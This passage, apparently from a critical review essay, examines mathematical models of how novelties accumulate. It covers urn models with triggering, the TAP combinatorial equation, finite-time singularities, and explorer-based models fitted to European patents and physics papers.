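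A constant c is reasonable for bacteria in a large dish with plenty of food, because each cell divides on its own schedule and twice as many cells produce twice as many divisions. It is much less reasonable for songs. If a song has fifty balls in a listener's urn, she is fifty times as likely to play it as a song with one ball, but the extra balls do not give her more time to listen. For one person, c falling as 1/T is more accurate.

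For a whole society, a constant c would be plausible if the number of people grew as fast as the number of balls. Bellina and colleagues make this assumption about population explicitly, by tying the rate of events to the number of explorers.

The clock also has a consequence that counts against it as an account of discovery, which is that events would grow exponentially even if nobody discovered anything new. If Pólya's urn starts with 1,000 colours and no others are added, D can never pass 1,000, yet draws still grow as e^(ρτ). In the triggering urn with ν = 0, the stock of unseen balls stays at N0, so D grows only linearly, by N0 per unit of time, while draws again grow as e^(ρτ). Whenever ρ is above ν, copying old elements sets the pace of events, which hardly fits the idea that discoveries drive the growth by opening up new possibilities.

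The other consequence is that once a colour has come up, its balls multiply as e^(ρτ) on average, whatever its age. In the example with a 15-year doubling time, the yearly use of any given element would double every 15 years, for ever. Old songs and technical terms would never go out of use. The ordinary urn also gives its earliest elements a permanent lead in the ranking, but it does not imply that their yearly use keeps rising.

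The rate of ringing is also a free parameter. Anyone can choose it to match any exponential growth in events, so the match does not test the model. The embedding proves that the urn is compatible with exponential growth, but it would explain that growth only if there were independent evidence that possibilities behave like the bacteria in the dish.

### Walks on networks of concepts

Several groups have made the urn more realistic, and their models might escape the limit on D. *Network dynamics of innovation processes* (Iacopini, Milojević and Latora, 2018) instead models discovery as a walk on a network whose links connect related ideas. A walker moves from idea to idea along the links, and its first visit to an idea is a novelty. Each time the walker uses a link, the link gets stronger, and the walker becomes more likely to use it again.

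In the basic version of such a walk, which Pemantle describes, a link's weight is one plus the number of times the walker has crossed it. Suppose an idea has three unused links, and the walker crosses one and comes straight back along it. That link now has weight 3 and the other two have weight 1 each, so the walker has a 60 per cent chance of taking the same link again.

Aletti and Crimaldi (2021), in *Twitter as an innovation process with damping effect*, note that this model can reproduce every Heaps exponent between 0 and 1. They add that it is useful only where researchers can reconstruct the network well from data, such as the publications of a scientific discipline.

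The range stops at 1 because, as in the urn, each step reaches only one idea. If the network is finite, D also cannot exceed the number of ideas in it, whereas the urn with triggering never runs out of new ideas.

In a network model, the shape of the network can slow down novelty. Even without reinforcement, a random walker on an endless straight line visits only about 1.6·√t different points in t steps, because it keeps returning to points it has already visited. On an endless three-dimensional grid, it keeps finding new points at a steady rate. A network model can thus trace β to the way ideas are connected, which the urn cannot do. But the steps of the walk, like draws from an urn, have no dates.

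### Urns that share their contents

In 2020 Iacopini, Latora and colleagues linked many urns in *Interacting discovery processes on complex networks*. Each urn belongs to one explorer, and explorers can use possibilities that their contacts in a social network have opened up. Explorers who are more central in the network discover faster.

This changes who finds things and how quickly, but it does not remove the limit. If each explorer makes one draw per round, no explorer can have more novelties than there have been rounds. A hundred explorers who each draw once a week can find a total of at most 5,200 new things in any year. They will usually find fewer, because contacts who share possibilities often find the same ones. Better connections can bring a group closer to its maximum, but raising the maximum requires more explorers or more frequent draws.

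### Damping the favourites

Aletti and Crimaldi changed the reinforcement instead. In the ordinary urn, the number of balls of a colour rises in proportion to how often that colour has come up. In theirs, the number can follow any increasing function of that count, including one that flattens out for very popular colours. They call this damping and tested it on Italian tweets, counting a new tweet as a novelty and a retweet, quote or reply as a repeat of the original.

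The preprint of the paper, *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021), reports results for two collections of tweets. The first, about migration, from early 2019, had 1,066,677 posts, of which 210,190 were new tweets. Reinforcement was proportional to a tweet's number of appearances up to about 157, then grew only as the square root. The most popular tweet appeared 3,694 times, so damping cut its weight to about a fifth of what proportional reinforcement would have given it. The second collection, about the early months of COVID-19, had 4,580,781 posts, and the change came at about 376 appearances.

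In both collections, D grew in proportion to t. Aletti and Crimaldi show that their model predicts this because damping holds back the most popular colours enough to stop repeats from crowding out novelties. New tweets therefore remain a constant share of posts, about 20 per cent for migration and 32 per cent for COVID-19.

Damping can therefore raise β to 1 even where the ratio ν/ρ for rare elements is below 1, as in the migration data, where it was about 0.88. But in this model, the number of novelties can grow at most in proportion to the number of posts. With ringing balls, damping would not make novelties arrive earlier, because the unseen balls would ring as before. It would only reduce the number of repeats between novelties.

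### Triggers that grow with each discovery

The model that comes closest to an exception makes triggering stronger as discoveries accumulate. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Time-Dependent Urn Models reproduce the full spectrum of novelties discovery* (published in a journal in 2025 as *Full spectrum of novelties in time-dependent urn models*), let the reinforcement ρ vary as a power of t and the triggering ν as a power of D. Their reason is that discoveries can be combined. A smartphone combines a phone, a camera, a music player and other devices, and the more devices there are, the more combinations each new one makes possible.

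How D grows depends on whether reinforcement or triggering strengthens faster. If reinforcement does, D may follow a power law with an exponent below 1, grow only logarithmically or stop growing. If triggering strengthens faster, D can grow in proportion to t, with nearly every draw a novelty. Even then, if reinforcement also strengthens over time, chance in the early draws can stop discovery permanently. In 1,000 simulated runs of up to 10,000 draws for each setting, the share of runs with linear growth approached 100 per cent as the exponent of triggering rose further above that of reinforcement.

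Even in the most favourable case, D grows no faster than t. Suppose the first novelty adds one new colour on balance, the second adds two, and so on. After 1,000 novelties, the urn holds about half a million unseen balls. If nearly every draw so far has been a novelty and ρ is 1, the chance that the next one will be too is about 99.8 per cent. That draw can still add only one to D, however many unseen balls are in the urn.

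The outcome changes completely if each of those balls has its own clock. Janson's condition no longer applies, because the number of balls added per ring grows without limit. With two starting colours, the number of unseen balls is roughly 2 + D²/2, and novelties occur at that rate:

dD/dτ = 2 + D²/2, and so D = 2·tan τ.

The tangent becomes infinite at τ = π/2, or about 1.57 time units. With one ring per ball every 43 years, the singularity comes after 68 years. After 65 years, this urn would have produced about 28 colours, compared with 7 for the urn with constant ν = 1. The number of colours would then grow from 28 to infinity in the remaining three years. The number of draws would become infinite at the same time, because D still cannot exceed t.

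The singularity requires both assumptions. Growing triggers alone make D at most proportional to t, and a constant clock with constant triggers gives exponential growth. Together, the two assumptions imply that each untried possibility is tried at the same constant rate, however many there are. At 1,000 elements, there would be half a million untried possibilities, and trying each of them once in 43 years would take about 11,500 trials a year. At 10,000 elements, it would take more than a million trials a year.

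## The case for combinatorial explosion

Kauffman and his colleagues attribute acceleration to the growing number of possible combinations. Four elements allow 11 combinations of two or more, ten allow 1,013, and twenty allow about a million. If each combination has the same yearly chance of producing something useful, like the untried balls that each had a clock, then every discovery raises the number of discoveries to expect next year. In the urn with constant triggers, by contrast, the rate of discovery depended on copying.

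### The TAP equation, term by term

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, put this idea into one line. If M(τ) is the number of elements in existence at step τ, then

M(τ+1) = (1 − μ)·M(τ) + Σ p_i·C(M(τ), i), summed over i = 2, 3, …, M(τ).

- **(1 − μ)·M(τ)** is the number of elements that survive from the previous step. The extinction rate μ is the share that falls out of use at each step.
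- **C(M, i)** is the number of different sets of i elements that one can pick from M. Four elements contain six pairs, four triples and one set of four.
- **p_i** (α_i in the paper) is the fraction of sets of size i that yield a new element in one step. It usually falls as i rises, because large combinations are harder to make work.

Each step in the TAP equation is a period of calendar time, such as a year. The urn model needed an extra assumption to match its steps to dates.

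In the simplest case, every p_i equals 1 and there is no extinction. Two elements form one pair, which makes a third element. Three elements form three pairs and one triple, so M becomes 7. Seven elements allow 120 combinations, which brings M to 127. The next step brings M to 2^127 − 1, or about 10^38, and the step after that brings it to a number with about 5 × 10^37 digits.

Part of this growth is double counting, because the pair that made the third element makes it again at every later step. Cortês and colleagues also ran a version without the repeats, in which the number of elements goes from 2 to 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17. Removing the repeats therefore hardly slows the growth.

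### A long plateau and a sudden take-off

With lower success rates, the number of elements barely grows for most of the run. Suppose every p_i is 0.01 and the process starts with two elements. They form only one pair, so a new element takes 100 steps. Three elements allow 4 combinations, which cuts the wait to 25 steps. Four allow 11 and five allow 26, with waits of about 9 and 4 steps. Each new element at least doubles the number of combinations, so each wait is at most half the one before, and the waits add up to no more than 200 steps. In their numerical runs, Cortês and colleagues counted the steps until M passed ten billion, which they call the blow-up.

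| Elements at the start | Success rate p | Extinction rate μ | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.004999 | 686 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | never |

Cutting the success rate by a factor of 100 makes the plateau roughly 100 times longer. Penalising large combinations also only postpones the blow-up. If each further element in a combination divides the chance of success by 10, 100 or 1,000, a process that starts with two elements blows up after 18, 144 or 1,392 steps, respectively.

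Extinction has a critical value, at which losses exactly cancel the first additions:

μ_critical = p·(2^M − M − 1)/M.

For two elements and p = 0.01, the critical extinction rate is 0.005. Above that rate all elements die out, and below it M still explodes. Even an extinction rate within 0.02 per cent of the critical value delays the explosion only from step 85 to step 686. Steady losses therefore cannot keep M constant, or make it grow moderately, for long.

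The plateau fits patents and papers poorly, since both have grown exponentially for decades. Cortês and colleagues address this with a two-scale version of the model, which adds a term for elements that people improve without combining them. If single elements give rise to new ones at 1 per cent per step and combinations succeed only once in a million, M grows exponentially at first. Combinations become the main source of new elements when M reaches about 17, at around step 210, and the earlier curve shows no sign of the change.

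The two-scale version makes the theory compatible with the patent record but also very hard to refute, because a century of steady exponential growth is then no evidence against a coming explosion. It also requires extremely small success rates. A thousand elements have about 10^301 combinations, so to add only ten elements a year, p would have to be around 10^−300, and the theory does not explain why it would be that small. Modellers who work with data usually avoid this problem by capping the size of a combination at four, which leaves a thousand elements with about 42 billion combinations.

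### Finite steps and infinite limits

In the TAP equation as written, each step adds a finite number of elements, so M can grow extremely large but stays finite after any number of steps.

The result changes when elements can appear at any moment. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) let each combination produce new elements at random times, at a fixed average rate. If M elements have a total rate λ_M, the average wait for the next element is 1/λ_M. If only pairs combine, each at a rate of one per unit of time, then λ_M is M(M−1)/2. Starting from two elements, the average waits are 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on. These add up to 2, so infinitely many elements appear within a finite time, which is two units on average.

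Steel and colleagues proved that, without extinction, an explosion occurs with probability 1 if some combinations of two or more elements can succeed. In their example starting with ten elements, it occurs after 241.7 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3. With extinction, the process either explodes or dies out; in ten simulated runs, seven exploded and three died out. Either outcome was possible until a run reached about 100 elements.

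The two versions agree until the doubling time becomes shorter than one step. For p = 0.01 and two starting elements, the smooth version becomes infinite at about step 78, and the stepwise version passes ten billion at step 85. The difference is mathematically real but has little practical importance, because no economy could follow either curve past that point.

### Fitting history

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. Koppl and colleagues argue that it needed no special cause, whereas other writers have credited it to Calvinism, England's institutions after 1688 or changes in the perceived dignity of commerce. People have tinkered with goods and combined them for at least 200,000 years, and a low, constant success rate is bound to produce a very long stagnation followed by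 a take-off. On this account, it was largely an accident that the take-off happened in England around 1800. Institutions can change the success rate, and a ruler who seizes or suppresses inventions lowers it, but such changes only affect when the take-off happens.

In their model M is the number of kinds of goods, and it multiplies output in a standard production function:

output = M × capital^(1/3) × population^(2/3).

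In the model, people can modify one good or combine up to four, starting with 50 or 88 goods in AD 1. The success rates are set so that output roughly follows world GDP to 2015. This is the most attractive version of the combinatorial case because a single rule covers both the stagnation and the take-off.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Koppl and colleagues take population from historical estimates, so the model does not have to explain the GDP growth that came from population growth. The number of goods, M, also looks wrong. If capital keeps pace with output, income per head rises as M to the power 3/2. The 11- to 17-fold rise in income per head that Koppl and colleagues estimate requires only five to seven times as many goods, or roughly 250 to 330 if the model starts with 50. Kauffman co-authored both this paper and one by Steel and colleagues that puts today's number of tools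 and goods in the billions. M in the GDP model is therefore a productivity index, and its fit to GDP is little evidence of how many things people have invented.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fit several records with different terms of the continuous equation. If only pairs interact, the yearly increase of N is proportional to the number of pairs, about N²/2. They apply this simplest form of hyperbolic growth to world population, with reproduction as the interaction between pairs.

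In the model of the great milestones in the history of the universe and of life, combinations can be of any size, and their success rate falls geometrically with size. The rate of new milestones, r, is then proportional to e^(bM) for some constant b, where M is the number of milestones so far. Each milestone multiplies r by the same factor, and milestones arrive at rate r, so r grows by b·r² per unit of time. The rate therefore grows hyperbolically, while the number of milestones grows only logarithmically until close to the singularity. In the model of world GDP, the increase in GDP is proportional to GDP times population, and GDP is proportional to the square of population.

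| Record | What interacts | Fitted date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 1000 to 2020 | Pairs of people | 2084 |
| World GDP, 700 to 2018 | GDP and population | 2048 |
| 27 milestones, from the Milky Way to the internet | Combinations of every size | 2058, give or take 18 years |
| 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the fall of communism | Combinations of every size | 2016, give or take 3 years |

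For US patents, their model has no singularity at all, because it measures growth against the number of technology codes instead of the year.

The distinction between a hyperbolic quantity and a hyperbolic rate is useful, and earlier writers had confused the two. But the mechanisms are doubtful. If births were proportional to the number of pairs of people in the world, doubling the population would double births per person. World population has grown from about 3 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion, so births per person should have nearly tripled, but the birth rate has roughly halved. The GDP fit also conflicts with the population fit. If GDP is proportional to the square of population, both must become infinite on the same date, but the fitted dates are 36 years apart, each with a stated error of less than a year.

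### Dates that move

Von Foerster's date for an infinite world population, 13 November 2026, has now passed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave an error of plus or minus five and a half years and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, so the exact day was a joke. Rocha (2026) points out, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to keep the population finite by acting as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

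The curve was nevertheless a serious fit to 24 population estimates, and it matched world population well for about three decades, until around 1993. After that the gap between the two grew quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the 1960 formula world population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula fails even at the far end of its error margin, which puts the singularity in the spring of 2032. On a simple hyperbola the yearly growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so that date would require growth of about 18 per cent a year now.

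The actual rate of world population growth is 0.83 per cent a year, according to *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures published by INED, the French demographic institute. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina 2026) reports that the rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent.

The refitted curve of Bellina and colleagues also already disagrees with population data. A singularity in 2084 implies growth of about 1.7 per cent this year, twice the real figure. In their own check, the curve predicts an increase of 120 million people in a year. The average from 2020 to 2023 was about 75 million, but they describe the two figures as agreeing. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, when this curve becomes infinite.

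The fitted date of the singularity depends heavily on where the data stop. Bellina and colleagues repeat an illustration from the 1960 paper, in which Charlemagne, with data up to 800, would have placed the singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon only 30. It was 69 years away with data to 1958 and is still 64 years away with data to 2020, so the date has moved back by almost sixty years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world economic and population growth over nearly two millennia, but its period ends in 1973, only a decade after the growth rate had peaked. A hyperbola can fit past data very well without indicating when it will stop fitting.

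The milestone dates are even weaker evidence. Earlier fits to the same two lists gave 2029 and 2027, while Bellina and colleagues get 2058 and 2016. The lists are also hand-picked. One combines the invention of zero and the fall of Rome in a single entry, and the Renaissance and the scientific method in another.

In the list of 27, which runs from ten billion years ago to five years before 2020, each milestone is on average a little over twice as far back as the next. Someone who described history in equal detail at every scale, with a few events for the last century, a few for the last millennium and a few for the last million years, would produce this pattern. The rate of milestones in their list would rise hyperbolically towards the present even if important events had always been equally frequent.

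Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity, which falls in 2058, is a product of the continuous limit and that the discrete model can forecast beyond it. They place the next two milestones in about 2045 and 2065. But their discrete scheme moves forward by one expected waiting time at each milestone, and those waits shrink by a constant factor, from 45 years to 30, 20, 13 and so on. The waits add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103. The scheme therefore only postpones the singularity, and steps of a fixed length would be needed to remove it.

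Koppl and colleagues drew a sensible lesson from the failed 1960 population forecast. They said that deciding whether a technological singularity is coming is both important and difficult, and they tried only to explain the past. The forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children, for reasons unrelated to combining inventions, so its failure does not refute the idea that inventions combine. But it removes what had looked like the best-documented case of hyperbolic growth continuing into the present.

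### When inventions go out of date

If combinations multiply as the TAP equation implies, something must be holding the explosion back. One candidate is that old technologies stop being useful as ingredients. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) showed that a constant extinction rate cannot prevent the explosion, but obsolescence that grows with the number of newer inventions can.

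In their model each new invention combines k earlier ones, and an invention becomes less likely to serve as an ingredient the more inventions have come after it. If this likelihood falls as a power law with exponent γ, the effective number of usable inventions grows only as N^(1−γ), where N is the total. The yearly number of new inventions then grows as

N^((1−γ)k),

and a singularity requires this exponent to be above 1, that is, k > 1/(1−γ). With pairs and γ = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the number of inventions explodes. With pairs and γ = 0.6, it is 0.8, and N grows only as the fifth power of time.

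If the likelihood falls exponentially instead, no singularity is possible whatever the value of k. Inventors can draw only on recent inventions, whose number stops growing. N at first grows hyperbolically and later by a constant number each year. Solé and colleagues describe the growing stock of forgotten technology as a "black hole", from which no ideas reach new inventions.

This shows that combination alone does not imply explosion, and it explains how early data could look hyperbolic when no singularity was coming. It is less successful at explaining the exponential growth of patents and papers, which most needs explaining. The power-law version produces exponential growth only if (1−γ)k equals exactly 1, for instance with pairs and γ = 0.5. Any other value eventually gives either an explosion or power-law growth, and nothing in the model moves γ towards the value required. Solé and colleagues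 also considered adding improvements to single inventions, which give exponential growth at first, but in their model ageing later makes that growth linear too.

Whether ageing prevents a singularity also depends on whether age is measured in inventions (intrinsic time) or in years. Suppose each invention stayed usable for thirty years. Close to a singularity, nearly all inventions would be recent, so losing the old ones would hardly matter and the explosion could still happen. Ageing prevents a singularity only if old inventions become obsolete sooner when new ones arrive faster.

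### No cross-talk, and no Heaps' law

The combinatorial and urn schools each have a fair criticism of the other. Kauffman objects in a 2019 book that the urn with triggering has no "cross-talk". A red ball brings an orange one into the urn and the orange one later brings a blue one, but red and blue never combine to make something new. Each colour descends from a single parent, whereas the aeroplane descends from both the glider and the internal combustion engine. In *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, Taalbi (2022) quotes this objection and adds that no one has shown that TAP reproduces Heaps' law or the other regularities of novelty. He also finds TAP's predictions too strong for some uses, since a firm whose possibilities grew explosively with experience would eventually make all the innovations.

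The urn whose triggering strengthens as D grows partly answers Kauffman's objection, but it still does not record which elements combined.

Taalbi's objection is harder to meet, because the TAP equation contains no repeats. Every event in it creates an element, so D equals t and β is 1. Suppose we add repeats by assuming that people use each existing element at a steady yearly rate. Repeats then grow in proportion to M, while novelties grow as M² when pairs combine, and faster when larger sets do. Novelties would come to make up nearly all events, but Heaps' law requires their share to shrink. For β = 0.5, t must grow as D², and with pair combinations the number of events per year must then rise as the cube of D. Whenever the number of elements grew tenfold, people would have to use each element, on average, a hundred times as often.

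The closest result to Zipf's law comes from a simulation by Steel and colleagues, who counted how many later elements descended from each element. After they dropped the rarest counts, the distribution roughly followed a power law with a slope of about −1.2. But Zipf's law concerns how often people use a thing, not how many descendants it has, and the researchers had not yet compared their result with patent data.

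## The case for a growing number of explorers

*The gold-rush effect* (Bellina and colleagues, February 2026) adds people to the urn model with triggering, because someone has to spend time trying the combinations. Each explorer draws from a shared urn at a steady pace, and discoveries attract new explorers, so output per year rises as more people draw. The model replaces an arbitrary assumption about how long each draw takes with the number of explorers, which researchers can check against databases of patents or papers.

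### Three rules and one growth rate

1. **Discovery.** Every event is a draw from the urn. P is again the chance that the next event is a novelty, the dD/dt of the urn's rate equation.
2. **Entry.** Each novelty brings in b new explorers on average, so dw/dD = b. If w0 explorers are present at the start, then w = w0 + bD.
3. **Work.** Explorers produce events at a constant average rate a, so dt/dτ = a·w. In the basic version nobody ever leaves.

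Take 100 explorers with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and suppose that half of all events are novelties. In the first year they produce 50 events, of which 25 are novelties, and these attract 10 newcomers. The next year 110 explorers produce 55 events and attract 11 newcomers. The population grows by 10 per cent a year, which is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5. Multiplying the three rules together gives the general result:

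(1/w)·dw/dτ = a·b·P.

The percentage growth of the population is constant only if P is constant. Bellina and colleagues set P to 1, so that every event counts as a novelty, and get

D = t = (w0/b)·(e^(abτ) − 1), with w = w0·e^(abτ).

Novelties, events and explorers then all grow exponentially at the rate ab, although no individual speeds up. To justify setting P to 1, the paper chooses ν = ρ = 1, the borderline urn in which D grows as t/log t, and treats this growth as close enough to linear over the range of its data.

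### Slower and faster entry

The number of newcomers per novelty need not be fixed, so the paper works through two other entry rules. The table shows how D grows over the years under each, with w0 = 0 and constants omitted.

| Entry rule | Explorers after D novelties | D if β = 1 | D if β is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: dw/dD = 1/D | log D | about τ·log τ | about τ^β |
| Linear: dw/dD = b | bD | exponential | τ^(β/(1−β)) |
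| Exponential: dw/dD = w | e^D | infinite at a finite date | infinite at a finite date |

Under the logarithmic rule, each novelty attracts fewer explorers than the one before. A million novelties attract only about 14 explorers, so the rate of novelties falls over calendar time much as it does per event.

The linear rule is the important one, and its result depends heavily on β. Heaps' law makes D grow as t^β. Since the number of explorers is proportional to D, events per year also grow as t^β, and solving dt/dτ ∼ t^β gives

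t ∼ τ^(1/(1−β)) and D ∼ τ^(β/(1−β)).

These are powers of calendar time. When β is below 1, growth cannot be exponential, however large b is, because P shrinks towards zero and the percentage growth rate shrinks with it.

| β | Events grow as | Novelties grow as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Gutenberg words) | τ^1.8 | τ^0.8 |
| 0.50 | τ^2 | τ |
| 0.68 (Last.fm songs) | τ^3.1 | τ^2.1 |
| 0.77 (Wikipedia pages) | τ^4.3 | τ^3.3 |

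Bellina and colleagues describe growth under the linear rule as superlinear for every β below 1, which is true of events but true of novelties only when β is above ½. When β is exactly ½, the number of novelties per year stays constant. With the Gutenberg exponent, it would fall every year even as the number of people searching grew.

Under the exponential rule, each novelty attracts newcomers in proportion to the number of people already exploring. With β = 1 and a = 1, the paper's solution is D = log(1/(1−τ)), which becomes infinite at τ = 1. The number of explorers is 1/(1−τ), a hyperbola. The paper offers this as a way to produce the finite-time singularities of the TAP equation through growth in the number of explorers instead of the number of combinations.

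### Patents and papers, 1980 to 2020

The data are 1,432,649 patents from the European Patent Office (EPO) and 7,047,964 papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Each patent or paper is one event, and only the first-listed inventor or author counts as its explorer. Each previously unseen set of codes or keywords counts as a novelty, a choice that by itself pushes β towards 1. To limit errors from different people being recorded as one, Bellina and colleagues dropped 7 inventors with more than 50 patents in a year and 58 authors with more than 100 papers.

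The number of people active in a given year rose along with the yearly number of patents and papers, and output per active person stayed at around one a year in both data sets. That rate may not look constant if co-authors are credited differently. However, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes nearly all the growth in computer-science papers between 2010 and 2025 to an increase in the number of authors.

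Bellina and colleagues calibrate the model by fitting two straight lines. The first relates the number of distinct explorers seen so far to the number of novelties, and its slope is b. The second relates events per year to the number of explorers. Its slope is a, and its intercept gives w0, the number of explorers the model needs at the start because patenting and physics were already well under way in 1980. They choose a fourth parameter, N0, the urn's starting stock of elements, to match the early years, when novelties came unusually fast.

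| | Patents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| New explorers per novelty (b) | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Events per year per explorer (a) | 0.0545 | 0.175 |
| Explorers at the start (w0) | 269,781 | 295,939 |
| Starting stock of elements (N0) | 120,000 | 13,000 |
| Events: simulated / actual | 1.38 / 1.43 million | 6.62 / 7.05 million |
| Distinct explorers: simulated / actual | 892,000 / 895,000 | 1.57 / 1.67 million |

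The simulated totals fall short by 0.3 to 6 per cent. The model also matches the frequencies of the elements, which follow a Zipf ranking with α close to 1, though ν = ρ guarantees that exponent.

These fits are a weaker test than they appear. The simulation takes its slopes from the same curves that it then reproduces, so if the two lines are straight, the match follows almost automatically. Straight lines are also easy to get here. The first line compares two running totals that can never decrease, and almost any such pair would give tiny p-values, like those below 10^−10 that the paper reports.

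The lines also don't show which way the influence runs. If governments and companies hired 3 or 4 per cent more researchers every year for reasons of their own, and each researcher produced at a steady pace with a steady share of novel output, the number of explorers would still be proportional to the number of novelties, even though the novelties had attracted nobody. The EPO treats patent applications as an early sign of investment in research. According to its *Demand for European patents exceeds 200 000 for first time* (2026), applications from China have tripled since 2016, while those from Germany fell by 2.2 per cent last year. National spending would give a reason for this difference, but novelties in a shared urn would not, because they are visible to everybody. Bellina and colleagues fit only the totals. A sharper test would check whether bursts of novelties in individual fields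 come before or after the newcomers.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina and colleagues had already explained exponential growth in patents without mentioning inventors. They noted that US patents have grown exponentially since about 1900, while the number of technology codes grew by a roughly constant amount each year until 1980. If patents come from combinations of codes, and each new code multiplies the possible combinations by a constant factor, then adding codes at a constant rate gives exponential growth in patents. The later explanation, based on a growing number of inventors, can fit the same curve. Its advantage is that inventors can be counted, whereas the fraction of combinations that succeed can only be inferred from the patent curve itself.

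The linear entry rule does not hold everywhere either. Santoro and colleagues fitted one urn to the projects that people worked on at the software site GitHub and another to the arrival of new users. The fitted parameters were ν = 22 and ρ = 29 for projects, and ν = 4 and ρ = 7 for users. In the long run, then, the number of projects grows as t^0.76 and the number of users as t^0.57, where t is total activity on the site. The number of users is therefore proportional to the number of projects to the power 0.75, whereas the linear rule requires a power of 1. If each user kept up a steady pace, total activity would grow with clock time τ as about τ^2.3, which is acceleration, but much slower than exponential growth.

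### What the closed formula predicts for 2020

The exponential formula has numbers in it now, so it can be checked. For patents ab is 0.0725, and 40 years of growth from 1980 gives

t = (269,781/1.33)·(e^(0.0725×40) − 1) ≈ 3.5 million.

The real total was 1.43 million. For papers, ab is 0.156, and the formula gives nearly 170 million, about 24 times the real total of 7.05 million. But the simulation with the same a, b and w0 came within a few per cent, so the error must come from the simplification P = 1.

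Dividing the number of explorers by b gives about 670,000 novelties among the patents and 1.9 million among the papers. Roughly half of all patents were therefore novelties (47 per cent), and roughly a quarter of papers (27 per cent). A constant P of that size changes the formula to

t = (w0/bP)·(e^(abPτ) − 1).

| | Patents: growth rate | Patents by 2020 | Papers: growth rate | Papers by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
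| Every event a novelty | 7.2% | 3.5 million | 15.6% | 170 million |
| Observed share of novelties | 3.4% | 1.25 million | 4.2% | 5.3 million |
| Actual total | | 1.43 million | | 7.05 million |

The correction brings both totals to roughly the right size. They are still too low, probably because the share of novelties was higher in the early years, and explorers who arrive early have the most time to add to the total.

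D can grow linearly with t without every event being a novelty. If only a quarter of events are novelties, the line has a slope of 1/4, and growth is still exponential but at a quarter of the rate. Bellina and colleagues fairly call the growth of novelties "near-linear", but this does not justify the slope of 1 they then use.

### Why the exponential cannot last

Where do a half and a quarter come from, if the urn with ν = ρ = 1 makes novelties ever rarer? Mostly from the starting stock. In the paper's variant of the urn, each novelty adds ν new colours instead of ν+1. If one treats all the starting elements alike, its rate equation has the solution

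t = (N0 + D)·log(1 + D/N0).

With N0 = 120,000, this gives 650,000 novelties in 1.43 million events, so 45 per cent of events are novelties. With N0 = 13,000, the share is 21 per cent after 7.05 million events. An urn that started from a single colour would have shares of only about 9 and 8 per cent after the same numbers of events. The exponential therefore depends on a near-linear stretch that is a long opening phase, in which explorers are still meeting elements that the model places in the urn beforehand. Something similar happens in the data, where a set of codes that inventors had already used in 1975 counts as new when it first appears after 1980.

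The opening phase ends gradually. By the same formula, the chance that the next item is a novelty had fallen by 2020 to 35 per cent for patents and 17 per cent for papers. Multiplying these chances by ab gives growth in the number of explorers of about 2.5 and 2.7 per cent a year respectively, well below the averages for the period. Actual EPO filings reached 201,974 in 2025, up 1.4 per cent on the year before, but the model describes a different series. Its calibrated line gives only about 63,000 patents for 2020, so the 1.43 million patents must be a selection from the office's filings.

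In the long run the slowdown has a definite form. For ν = ρ, Tria and colleagues showed that D approaches [ν/(ν+1)]·t/log t. Once the newcomers far outnumber the original w0, the third rule becomes

dt/dτ = c·t/log t, with c = abν/(ν+1).

Write L for log t. Then dL/dτ = c/L, so L² increases by 2c every year, and

t ∼ e^(√(2cτ)).

This grows faster than any power of τ but slower than any exponential, so on a logarithmic chart the curve keeps rising but flattens. Each doubling takes (log 2)²/c years longer than the one before. With ν = 1, that is 13 years for the patent values of a and b, and 6 years for the paper values. The variant that adds ν colours has c = ab, which halves these figures.

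The model therefore has no exponential regime at its chosen parameters. Its growth can look exponential for a few decades, and 41 years of data are too few to distinguish the two curves with any confidence. If ν were greater than ρ, P would settle at a constant and growth would be truly exponential, but the Zipf exponent would fall below 1.

### Explorers who leave

Bellina and colleagues point out that their basic model overestimates the time between one person's outputs. If nobody leaves and each explorer produces events at the rate a, the average wait is 1/a, which is 18.35 years for patents and 5.71 years for papers. In the data, the waits are 2.34 and 1.53 years.

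Even these figures are too favourable to the model. They are calculated on the assumption that first events by newcomers make up a vanishing share of all events, since that share is b/log t in theory. In the data, 62 per cent of the patents and 24 per cent of the papers are the first from their explorer since 1980. Because these events take up much of the yearly total, the paper's formula for the wait, 1/(a(1−φ)), where φ is the share of first events, gives about 49 years for patents and 7.5 years for papers.

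Adding an exit rate μ, the chance that an explorer leaves in any given year, solves this problem. Only some of the people ever seen are then still active, and each of those can be much busier. If the population grows at the rate ab, the active share settles at ab/(ab+μ), and the average wait ℓ becomes b/(ab+μ). Matching ℓ to the observed waits gives an exit rate of 0.43 for papers and 0.50 for patents, which means that half of all active inventors leave each year.

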